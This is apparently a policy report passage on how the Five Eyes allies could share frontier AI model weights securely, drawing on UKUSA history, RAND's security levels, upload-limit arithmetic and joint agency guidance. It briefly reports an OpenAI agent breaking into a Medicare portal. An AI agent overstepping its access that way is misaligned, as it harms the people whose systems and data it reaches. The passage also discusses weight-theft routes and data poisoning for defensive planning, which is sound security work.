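According to the 1956 draft in the London Signal Intelligence Board's file, the American and British boards wrote the security principles together and kept them under review. Each government had to base all its regulations for protecting communications intelligence on these principles. Under the 1946 rules, an agency or ministry could adapt the wording to its needs but could not change the substance, and each side sent its regulations to the other before issuing them. A version of the principles released by the NSA also provides for the parties to exchange regulations, as an aid to "uniform interpretation".

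A British official could therefore read the American rules and object if they looked weaker than Britain's, but he could not tell from the rules whether the Americans followed them. The main text of the 1956 draft gives neither party a right to inspect the other's buildings. Liaison officers inside a partner's agency would have seen a good deal, but inspection was not their job.

The two founders, the United States and Britain, negotiated the principles, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept a British rule book called IRSIG.

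In the 1956 draft, the founders left parts of the security appendix for the boards to settle later, because the American board was reviewing how it sorted communications intelligence into categories and NSA wanted to avoid raising anything controversial on the subject. NSA's list of released papers includes a new version of the appendix dated July 1959.

The draft let either board have a codeword replaced if it alone thought a change was necessary, so a board that suspected a leak did not have to persuade the other first. A similar rule would suit an agreement to share an AI model, letting either side demand new passwords or encryption keys without having to prove a breach.

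### When the grades do not match

Governments grade secrets by how much damage a leak would do, and partners use tables of equivalents to match their grades to each other's. The matching matters because the handling rules depend on the grade. Under the 1956 draft, staff could send one category of intelligence unencrypted in an urgent operation if it was graded CONFIDENTIAL, but not if it was graded higher. If Britain had graded something CONFIDENTIAL that the United States considered SECRET, the rules would have let a British officer send it unencrypted when an American officer would have had to encrypt it.

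These tables also go out of date when a country changes its scheme. In 2014 Britain cut its grades to OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The United States kept CONFIDENTIAL, which no longer has an exact British match. British staff can guard an American CONFIDENTIAL document as SECRET, which costs more, or keep it with OFFICIAL material, which Americans may find too loose. Whichever choice the two governments record in a table, one of them will get more or less protection than its own rules provide.

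Partners can avoid some of this by agreeing on the protection itself, which accreditation is supposed to check. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier and block sound. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if staff may leave secret material out, or within 15 if they lock it in approved containers. A foreign inspector could check these things without knowing what the host calls its grades.

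### Shared ciphers and a shared military board

The founders wanted messages between the agencies to have the same protection on both sides, not just equivalent protection. The 1956 draft required "common cryptographic aids" for joint traffic, with the partners helping each other obtain equipment. A 1953 version also made one representative of each agency responsible for watching for communications problems. The long-term aim was for machines to encrypt all messages as they sent them, which would improve speed and accuracy and free staff for interception.

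When allies use the same equipment, one flaw exposes all of them. Thiergart and colleagues address this by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites, an idea they take from the NSA's "Rule of Two". Two allies could adapt this by each supplying one of the devices. An attacker would then have to defeat both, and neither government would have to trust the other's device completely. The allies would still have to decide who holds the keys at any site they share.

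The five countries also have a board for ordinary military communications. According to the encyclopedia article *Combined Communications-Electronics Board*, each country sends one senior representative, and the board considers any matter a member refers to it. It sponsors the Allied Communications Publications, which the members issue by common agreement. The UK government's *UK hosts Five Eyes Combined Digital Leadership Forum* describes a meeting in Portsmouth between the board and the five countries' chief information and data officers.

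The board exists mainly to make its members' communications systems work together, so its record is weak evidence that they protect secrets equally well. But its method is worth copying, because a standing board lets five countries maintain a single agreed text. If they negotiated standards in pairs, they would need ten agreements and would have to amend all ten whenever a standard changed.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

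*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, provides the nearest thing to a common security scale for models. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways someone might steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

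| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login, limits on who can reach sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
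| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that of the most sensitive intelligence, eight layers |

RAND expects cost and effort to rise steeply from one security level to the next. Much of the burden is lost convenience. At SL4, a developer loses more productivity than at any lower level and may have to change how it builds data centres. Some SL5 measures could take years to put in place. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

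The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two allies could therefore both accept "SL4" as their standard and mean different things by it, as they might with CONFIDENTIAL. RAND calls its lists benchmarks, not a complete standard.

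RAND also warns that a less secure extra copy leaves the weights open to theft, however well the owner protects the original. Even equally secure copies add risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a year and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 9.75% with two sites and about 23% with five. A common standard can lower the risk at each site, but a group that gives every member a copy needs safer sites than a single owner does to keep overall risk the same.

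### From benchmark to draft standard

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Around 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from AI companies. The task force aims to enable a developer to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

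The first draft of its standard, from March 2026, covers the parts that take longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights sit in an enclave that is inside a single building and runs only tested and signed software. The enclave belongs to a larger network with no connection to the outside world. If two enclaves need to exchange more data than the limit on outgoing traffic allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

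A developer could not serve an ally over the internet from such a network, but the draft allows the network to include distant offices that meet the same physical rules and connect through encrypted links. In principle, an Australian agency could build one of these offices in Canberra and send questions to a model whose weights stay in the United States.

Staff vetting would then become a problem. The draft creates five grades of company clearance, and only people with the highest may enter a protected area without an escort. An Australian intelligence agency would probably refuse to let an American company vet its officers, so the company would have to accept Australian government clearances instead, which would require another table of equivalents. This might benefit the company, because the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. An allied agency may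 well be better than a developer at vetting staff and guarding buildings, but worse at securing AI chips.

The chips are a weak point for everyone. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer around them, and that commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. These weaknesses matter a great deal if the chips are in another country. Chipmakers need years to add stronger protections, so allies would have to ask for them years in advance.

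IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since called for an American national effort to reach the top level, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has created a separate five-level scale for the ideas behind a model. Ideas are harder to contain than weights because someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation. An agreement that covered training methods would need this second scale too.

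It is less clear what level developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but says that none of this is public. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data, which is similar to a measure on RAND's list for SL4, though SL4 requires other measures too. The Medicare breach of June 2026 suggests that OpenAI was far from SL5 then, since an internal agent could reach the public internet. The breach does not show that anyone could have stolen the weights.

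It is hard to demand much stronger security from an ally than from the developer. If the American developer holds the original model at security level 3 (SL3), a British copy held at SL5 adds little risk, but a capable state would attack the original instead.

### The arithmetic of an upload limit

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre each second is easy to write into an agreement because it can be expressed as a number. A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so an owner can set such a limit and still serve users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its cables, whatever method they used.

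A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second, and 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) over one that carries 10 megabits per second. The table also shows how much ordinary text each line could carry in a 30-day month, at 4 bytes per token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Text it can carry in a month |
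|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 81 trillion tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 8.1 trillion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 810 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 81 billion tokens |

If a quarter of the 300 billion monthly tokens that OpenAI quoted for NATO were output, a line of 1 megabit per second could just carry them, as long as demand stayed steady. A thief who took over that line would need about three months to copy out the model's weights, and by then most of the average four-month lead over open models would be gone. Such a strict bandwidth limit looks practical for a data centre that serves one large government customer, but not for one that also serves the general public.

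The times in the table assume that the thief uses the whole line, which would stop customers' answers from arriving, so somebody should notice. A more patient thief who used a tenth of a 10-megabit line would also need 93 days. But compression makes a copy quicker to move, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns, so planners should expect shorter times. The limit also has to apply to every cable out of the building, including any that engineers use for maintenance. Thiergart and colleagues stress that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output users need.

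An upload limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive or misusing the model where it is, and it hardly slows the theft of a training method that fits on a few pages. It is also weak against distillation. The Chinese campaigns against Claude involved roughly 80 billion tokens, which would fit through even the slowest connection in the table in a month. After a weight transfer, the limit protects the owner only against outside thieves, because the recipient controls the cables.

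RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind, since a classified translation service can tolerate a connection that would be too slow for a public chatbot.

Owners can also reduce how much data needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they go out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user. An ally could run the weaker model in its own country and send the strong one only the questions that need it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests also blocking any outgoing message that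 does not answer an incoming request.

### A procedure for accepting each other's sites

A separate RAND study of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care finds that compliance depends on capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The Five Eyes principles of the 1940s and 1950s set the requirements, but the partners' exchange of rule books did very little to verify compliance. For model weights, the partners could add the rest of these elements in five steps.

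1. Common level. For each model, the governments and the developer choose a security level and write out what it requires, including the upload limit in figures. The developer's own sites have to meet it as well. An allied site that holds weights should need at least the level that protects the original, while an office that only sends questions can manage with less.

2. Common tests. The partners agree on how to check each requirement. Testers might try to send a dummy file of the model's size out of the building, talk their way past the guards, and use an ordinary employee's account to copy the weights. They should repeat the tests after any major change to the site.

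3. Inspection by a partner. The host's national authority approves the site first, and then a small team from another member watches some of the tests and picks others without notice. In the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief approves its buildings. That may do for a company protecting its own property, but an ally that sends classified questions to the building needs someone independent.

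4. Remedy. The inspectors grade each defect and set a date for its repair. The host must remove the most serious ones immediately, even if the model has to go offline.

5. Loss of approval. If the host misses the date, the owner stops sending new weights to that site until it passes another test. The inspectors have to record the defect in writing, so that a government cannot withdraw approval over a trade dispute and call it security.

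Suppose American inspectors find that a British site limits the speed of its main line but has left a maintenance line open at 1 gigabit a second. A thief could copy the weights out through it in an afternoon. The British would disconnect the line that day and have, say, 30 days to limit its speed and repeat the test. Meanwhile, they could keep using the weights they already had, because disconnecting the line had ended the danger. If they refused to disconnect it, the United States could only respond by withholding the next version.

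The procedure should work in the other direction too. If British inspectors found a similar line at the developer's site in the United States, Britain could stop sending classified questions there. Britain would have no power over the weights, but losing a government customer might still prompt the company to act.

### How much to show an inspector

States have good reasons to resist inspection by a partner. Both countries would then hold a list of the site's defects, which would help anyone who wanted to break in, including the partner. Companies also worry that an inspector may learn how they train and run their models. Harsh penalties could make inspection less informative, because a host that expects to lose access over a bad report has a reason to hide its problems.

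Even rivals have found ways to limit what inspectors learn. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. The observed country can check the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. For a data centre, the host could similarly provide the test equipment and let the visitors examine it first. They would see whether the dummy file got out without needing a plan of the whole network.

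Some checks may not need a visit. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can cryptographically prove their identity and whether they are running approved software. An owner in California could then check machines in Britain every hour, whereas an inspector might come once a year. But the owner would learn little about the guards or staff, and could not fully trust a chip in somebody else's building until chipmakers design chips to resist physical attack.

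The partners could also adapt the 1956 rule on withheld methods. The host would keep the full technical findings on its own premises. The partner would learn the result of each test, how serious any defect was and when it was repaired. For example, a finding that "an uncapped line could have carried the whole model out in three hours" is enough for the model's owner to decide whether to send the next version, without revealing where the line is.

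When a security defect at an ally's site may have let an intruder in, the model's owner quickly needs the technical details and logs to work out whether the weights were stolen and whether its own sites have the same flaw. A state that cannot agree to provide them should settle for hosted access, which gives the owner far less reason to inspect the state's buildings.

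## Giving developers and start-ups joint security advice

The Five Eyes governments use published advice to try to reach the ministries, utilities and start-ups that work with AI, because inspectors cannot visit them all as they can the few buildings that hold a frontier model's weights. The governments' cyber security agencies write joint documents about AI, and their domestic security services run a separate campaign for technology start-ups. All of the advice is public, and following it is voluntary.

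### Running a model that someone else built

The most relevant document for model sharing is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), an 11-page guide for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes customers who only use a model that another organisation runs, so it suits an ally that has received weights but offers little to one with hosted access. The NSA intended it mainly for defence companies and the operators of American national security systems.

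The agencies start with the computers and network around the model. The person responsible for an organisation's cyber security should also be responsible for the AI system. The organisation should require the developer to supply a threat model, an analysis of how someone might attack the system, and should consider its security needs when writing the contract. Staff should inspect a new model in an isolated area before using it, because it may contain malicious code. Once in use, the model should run in a sealed-off part of the system behind a firewall that admits only approved connections. Operators also need a way to cut all incoming connections at once in an emergency.

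The agencies recommend encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in a separate hardware device, and requiring two authorised people to act together to reach them. The weights should be stored in a vault or an isolated enclave, and any interface to them should return only the data a task requires. Some of this resembles what RAND asks for at SL3 and SL4, but the agencies give no figures, so an organisation with a guarded building and one with a locked server room could both claim to "aggressively isolate" their weights.

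The agencies advise operators to base access on a person's role and to require a second login factor and dedicated workstations for administrators. They want outside experts to attack the system before it goes live. They also want logs of the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, kept in storage that nobody can alter. They list frequent or repetitive input as a warning sign, which is also how Anthropic recognised the Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies do not ask the operator to tell the developer what the logs show.

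### What the later documents add

Each document has its own list of signatories:

| Document | American signatories | Other Five Eyes countries | Countries outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | None |
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, New Zealand, UK | None |
| Principles for AI in industrial systems, December 2025 | CISA, NSA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Germany, Netherlands |
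| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, May 2026 | CISA, NSA | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | None |
| *The AI shift in cyber risk*, June 2026 | CISA, NSA | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | None |

The 2025 data guide does not list Canada as a signatory, and neither does NSA's announcement, so the omission is not a misprint. The agencies evidently decide who will sign each document separately. This makes it easy to bring in a useful outsider, but it also means a signature shows little beyond agreement with that one text.

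*AI Data Security* (2025), by NSA and partner agencies, covers the data used to train and run models. One of the agencies' main concerns is poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to change how a model behaves. The damage can spread to any model built on the first. The agencies recommend a signed, unalterable record of where data came from and who changed it. This record could also serve as the register of training data that a derived model needs.

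They also suggest that organisations consider demanding a formal certificate that an outside model is free of *known* compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a good deal, since a developer that had never checked could honestly sign. Their rule that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input would work well for shared models. A commercial model's answer to a secret question would then also be classified as secret.

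CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) adds a new subject, physical safety. Operational technology is the equipment that runs things like dams and water treatment works. A model may become less accurate as a plant changes, or distract operators with false alarms. Staff who rely on it may forget how to run the plant by hand. An ally runs a similar risk if its analysts rely on a borrowed model.

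On 1 May 2026 the agencies published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically on the subject. Organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put containing or reversing mistakes ahead of efficiency, according to a passage reproduced in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). An intelligence service that followed this advice literally could not use an agent on its intercepts, which is much of what it would want a frontier model for.

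Seven weeks later, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Advice about deploying agents carefully could not have helped Services Australia, which had not deployed the agent. But the guide is also for organisations that design and develop agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), so OpenAI was among its intended readers.

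The joint statement of 22 June 2026 came three days after the breach, which none of the governments yet knew about. The signatories were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for the United Kingdom, and Nick Andersen and David Imbordino for the United States. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took this to mean that dangerous models were months from public release. The signatories did not claim this, and they gave no evidence for their timeline.

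The Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked business leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. It may still be the right advice, because if AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, a company that updates its software once a month is in more danger than before. The Medicare portal's public reporting page is an example of the internet exposure covered by the first request.

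The agencies also urged defenders to use AI. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this advice came only weeks after the US order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US had therefore just restricted some of the strongest tools for that work.

### Advice for start-ups

The campaign for start-ups, Secure Innovation, came from another group from the same five countries. On 17 October 2023 the heads of the domestic security services (Australia's ASIO, Canada's CSIS, the FBI, MI5 and New Zealand's NZSIS) appeared in public together for the first time, at Stanford University. According to MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023), they warned that states were stealing companies' technology. They also presented five principles: know the threats, and secure your environment, products, partnerships and growth.

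Britain already had its own guidance for start-ups a year before all five countries launched versions of it on 28 October 2024, according to NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024). The wording varies a little between countries, and the Government of Canada's *Secure Innovation* is also meant for researchers and university leaders.

Suppose a ten-person company in Leeds has fine-tuned an open model to find faults in the software that runs water treatment works. *Secure Innovation* (2023), the British version of the advice, comes from MI5's protective security arm (NPSA) and GCHQ's cyber security centre (NCSC). It advises the company to put a board member in charge of security and identify the assets it could not survive losing. The founder takes the job herself and lists the fine-tuned weights, the customers' network plans, and a file of faults that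 the customers have not yet repaired. A saboteur would probably want that file most. Only four of the staff need any of these assets, so she removes everyone else's access, which costs almost nothing.

A venture fund then offers £3 million and asks to examine the technology before it commits. The advice is to check who the investor is and be strategic about what to share and when. She looks up the fund's owners at Companies House, the British company register, which NPSA lists as a resource. She also searches for anything that contradicts what the fund has told her, and checks whether the government might want to review the deal under the National Security and Investment Act. For now, she gives the fund a demonstration but no access to the weights.

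The booklet includes a case that justifies her caution. A British engineering company accepted a foreign takeover offer and agreed to reveal technology to the buyer in return for part of the price. Two years later, the buyer had still not completed the purchase. The company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the buyer, and was facing administration, a form of insolvency.

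Her suppliers include a cloud provider, a foreign firm that labels training data, and the developer of the open model. The New Zealand version, GCSB and NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*, recommends a "software bill of materials", a formal record of the components in a product and where they came from. She can compile one. If she also follows the agencies' AI guides, she will inspect the open model in isolation and ask its developer to certify the training data. A large developer may well ignore a request from a company of ten people. If it does, she has to accept the risk or choose another model.

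When she needs a contractor for three months, she applies the same checks as for permanent staff, because the advice makes no exception for temporary workers. The checks should depend on the role, and this contractor will handle the weights, so she looks into his identity, right to work, job history, references, finances and criminal record. Afterwards, she should watch for unusual behaviour and make it easy for people to raise concerns. NPSA and NCSC cite an attempt in 2020 to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software, which failed because the employee reported it.

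A Canadian university then asks for a copy of the weights for a joint project. Sending them may require an export licence, since British controls can cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The New Zealand agencies suggest an agreement that limits use to a specific purpose, much like the one the British and American governments made in 1961. They also tell founders to think about how they will get their information back afterwards. The founder could never be sure that the university had deleted every copy, so she offers hosted access instead. Because the countries share common advice, the university can find similar warnings in the Canadian version and should not be surprised by her answer.

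Finally, one of her engineers flies to a conference abroad. The advice recommends travel procedures and warns that a foreign government may have legal access to data stored in or sent through its country. He takes a laptop that holds only his slides, and the company can erase it remotely if he loses it.

After perhaps a few weeks of work, the company is much harder to steal from. But if a ministry in Ottawa asked how secure it was, the founder could only send a folder of policies. The company might roughly meet SL1 and parts of SL2, but nobody has tested whether it does.

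### Evidence of uptake

According to NCSC, over 500 British companies had used an online tool to make a Secure Innovation action plan by October 2024. That appears to be the only public figure on uptake, and it doesn't show whether the companies improved their security. NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* describes a later British scheme that offers to pay part of the cost of a security review for up to 500 early-stage organisations. The government could provide much better evidence by publishing how many firms took part and what the reviews found.

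There seem to be no comparable figures for the other four countries, or for any of the AI documents. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* predicts that organisations will adopt the guide on agents, but Forrester is promoting a related framework. Some defence contractors may follow NSA's 2024 guide closely without outsiders knowing.

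One small piece of evidence suggests otherwise. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that after the June 2026 statement, an executive at the security company Check Point called for a global coalition to write a best-practice guide for businesses and governments. The agencies had been publishing joint AI guides for more than two years by then. He may have wanted something broader or thought little of the existing guides.

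### Turning advice into something a partner can check

An ally could not safely send model weights to a site on the basis of this guidance. It sets no security level that an inspector could certify, and it is voluntary. It is also mostly for users of AI, although the 2024 guide refers developers to an earlier document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), and the guide on agents is partly for developers. But neither a start-up booklet nor general advice to design systems securely is enough to protect a frontier developer whose likely attackers include the best-funded intelligence services in the world.

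The best argument for it is that common standards have to start with common wording. The founders of the Five Eyes began with shared security principles and let each country write its own rules, and Secure Innovation follows the same pattern. But the 1946 principles were binding from the start, which limits the comparison. Political support for going further is mostly general. The Five Country Ministerial (2024) promised to keep aligning the five countries' work on secure AI, and by August 2026 the ministers were promising timely access to frontier models, but without an accompanying security standard.

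But officials could start from the 2024 guide, which already links many of its measures to numbered goals from CISA. An agreement could replace the guide's "shoulds" with requirements that a partner can test. The figures below are only examples.

| What the agencies advise | What an agreement could require |
|---|---|
| Two people must act together to reach the weights | A tester with one administrator's account fails to read or copy them |
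| Operators can cut all incoming connections in a major incident | They do it within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill |
| The organisation logs inputs and outputs in unalterable storage | It keeps the logs for a year and gives the owner relevant extracts within 48 hours of an incident |
| Staff evaluate each new version before using it | They run a test set that both governments chose, and share the results |
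| Outside experts test the system | A team that the partner has approved tests it every year and after any major change |

All four of America's partners signed the guide on which the left-hand column is based, so the negotiators could start by negotiating the numbers. The governments could then make the right-hand column binding by writing it into their contracts with developers and cloud companies, without waiting for new laws.

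## Dividing the work and keeping exchange reciprocal

Allies that agree on common tests for a model still have to decide who will run them, because few governments have enough specialists to check every frontier model for every danger. The Five Eyes agencies had a similar problem in monitoring the world's communications. There is uneven evidence that they solved it by giving each agency a region, as people often say, and the founders were wary of dividing the work that way.

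### Who listens where

The firmest evidence is in the declassified papers, which cover only the early years. A 1955 appendix on codebreaking, in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010), rejected giving one side sole responsibility for major tasks as "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. Instead, NSA and GCHQ would suggest ways to avoid duplication and agree on new tasks as they arose. Even after informally dividing tasks, they would keep exchanging all raw traffic (unprocessed intercepts) unless one side agreed to go without. NSA blacked out much of the appendix's detail before releasing it.

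Leaked documents show a clearer division of work by 2013. An NSA paper from that April described the Australians as "solely responsible" for reporting on several targets in the Pacific, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, because of their languages and location. New Zealand had an "area of responsibility" in the Southwest Pacific, according to documents that The Intercept (2015) obtained from the whistleblower Edward Snowden. A paper on Canada by NSA (2013) describes Canada's access to places that the United States could not reach and the covert sites it opened at NSA's request.

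The rest of the usual account of which member covers which region comes from secondary books and reference sites. According to Military Wiki, for example, each member officially leads on a different part of the globe. That may be broadly right, but these sources are much weaker evidence than an agency's own paper.

| Member | Reported share of the work | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sole reporting on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and other targets in the Pacific area | Leaked NSA paper |
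| New Zealand | The Southwest Pacific | Leaked documents, through press reports |
| Canada | Places closed to the United States | Leaked NSA paper |
| Canada | The northern parts of the former Soviet Union | Secondary accounts |
| Britain | Europe and western Russia | Secondary accounts |
| United States | Most other regions, with some overlap | Secondary accounts |

These regions seem to divide reporting more than collection. The NSA's 2013 list of what New Zealand collected for it, which The Intercept published with the New Zealand Herald, includes China, Pakistan, India, Iran and South American diplomatic messages. In 2009, New Zealand's satellite station at Waihopai also began collecting everything it could and sharing it through an NSA search system. According to a 2011 British memo, GCHQ could search the station's full feed. One agency therefore wrote the reports on a region while others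 could still examine the raw material, which is close to what the founders wanted.

### Why small members had something to offer

An agency can intercept many signals only from certain places. Australia collected satellite communications at Geraldton and Darwin, both of which the scholar Desmond Ball had identified in a monograph. Britain intercepts traffic from transatlantic cables at Bude in Cornwall. NSA had far more money and staff than its partners, but it still needed their locations. It assessed that New Zealand provided "valuable access not otherwise available".

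Language skills were useful too. According to DW's *Snowden papers cause stir in New Zealand*, New Zealanders translated and analysed messages that other members had intercepted.

A good location did not help much without decent equipment. In 1954, a technical report found New Zealand's station at Waiouru to be "of marginal value only" because its old receivers could not pick up the main targets (Filer, 2019, *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*). After the station got better equipment and training, allies sometimes asked it to take over a signal that atmospheric conditions had made hard for them to hear. During the Falklands War of 1982, it monitored Argentine naval traffic for Britain.

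An NSA history reprinted in Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025) says that limits on what partners may see can be relaxed in view of their "unique technical capabilities or superior access to signals".

### What the payments to GCHQ bought

The 1956 text made exchange the default but did not require each side to supply equal amounts. Later British papers describe GCHQ as worrying a great deal about whether it was giving enough.

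Hopkins and Borger (2013), in *NSA pays £100m in secret funding for GCHQ*, used documents from Snowden to report that NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. They list payments of £22.9 million in 2009, £39.9 million in 2010 and £34.7 million in 2011/12. These add up to £97.5 million, so the headline figure probably includes some of the £15.5 million that NSA put towards redeveloping GCHQ's site at Bude. NSA also paid half the cost of one of Britain's main listening operations in Cyprus.

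These sums were small for both governments. The payment for 2011/12 was less than 2% of the £1.88 billion budget that Britain's three intelligence agencies shared soon afterwards. But the money arrived while GCHQ was cutting staff, and in return GCHQ had to consider American wishes when it set priorities. In 2010 GCHQ admitted that it "still remains short of the full NSA ask". GCHQ "must pull its weight and be seen to pull its weight", according to another British paper.

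That second paper also explains why GCHQ was so anxious. It estimated that 60% of Britain's high-value intelligence came from NSA reports or NSA collection, and losing that would have been far worse than losing £35 million a year. A Cabinet Office spokesman told the reporters that "the benefits flow in both directions", which is surely true, but Britain had more to lose.

GCHQ listed Britain's legal regime among its planned "selling points", alongside geography and partnerships, because British rules constrained it less than American rules constrained NSA. This should worry anyone designing an AI arrangement, since an ally with little else to offer might similarly compete for access to models by promising lax rules on testing them or on supplying personal data.

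Partners can also cooperate without the larger one paying. Canada received no money from NSA's main signals budget in 2013, although NSA sometimes paid for research and technology on joint projects. During the confrontation with Indonesia, under a 1964 signal declassified by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023), the Australian Army was to pay for a site at Labuan in Borneo and the British Army for one at Kuching. An army that provided a shared facility would generally not bill the other for it. Having each government pay for its own tests is a sensible default for testing models, since a government that paid for an ally's tests might also expect to choose them.

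### Losing influence before access

A partner can keep receiving intelligence while having little say, as New Zealand did in its early years. Its station at Waiouru needed at least 26 people but for years had between 12 and 20. Top secret reports from allies still arrived in Wellington. But according to sources in Filer's history, the joint centre in Melbourne told the station what to intercept, and the station had no significant input into targets. Until 1980, New Zealand dealt with American signals agencies through Australia and Britain.

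New Zealand's case is only partial evidence that a weak partner loses influence before access, because New Zealand never had much influence to lose. GCHQ's experience fits the same pattern. Hopkins and Borger describe complaints and pressure over priorities when GCHQ fell short of American expectations, but no cut in access. The United States did restrict New Zealand's access in 1985, but because of a dispute over nuclear ships rather than poor performance.

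Trying to remain useful can also distract a small partner from its own needs. In 1985/86 another New Zealand station intercepted 165,174 messages, from targets including Laos, Egypt and East Germany. Yet the country's signals agency apparently had no warning when French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985. The case is a reminder that what an ally values is not always what a country needs, although different priorities might not have revealed the plot. Thirty years later, the New Zealand Herald reported that Prime Minister John Key had called sending troops to Iraq "the price of the club", meaning the other Five Eyes members.

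### What the other four can offer for AI

AISI is Britain's main asset. It has specialist staff, test methods and experience with models from several competing developers, so it can compare those models in ways no single developer can. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because developers take part voluntarily, AISI cannot demand a model that a company or Washington holds back.

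Canada's strength is research. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canadian governments renewed a 2024 partnership between AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on standards that let each country recognise the other's security practices. They will also regularly exchange information about models' capabilities, risks and test methods, and send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels".

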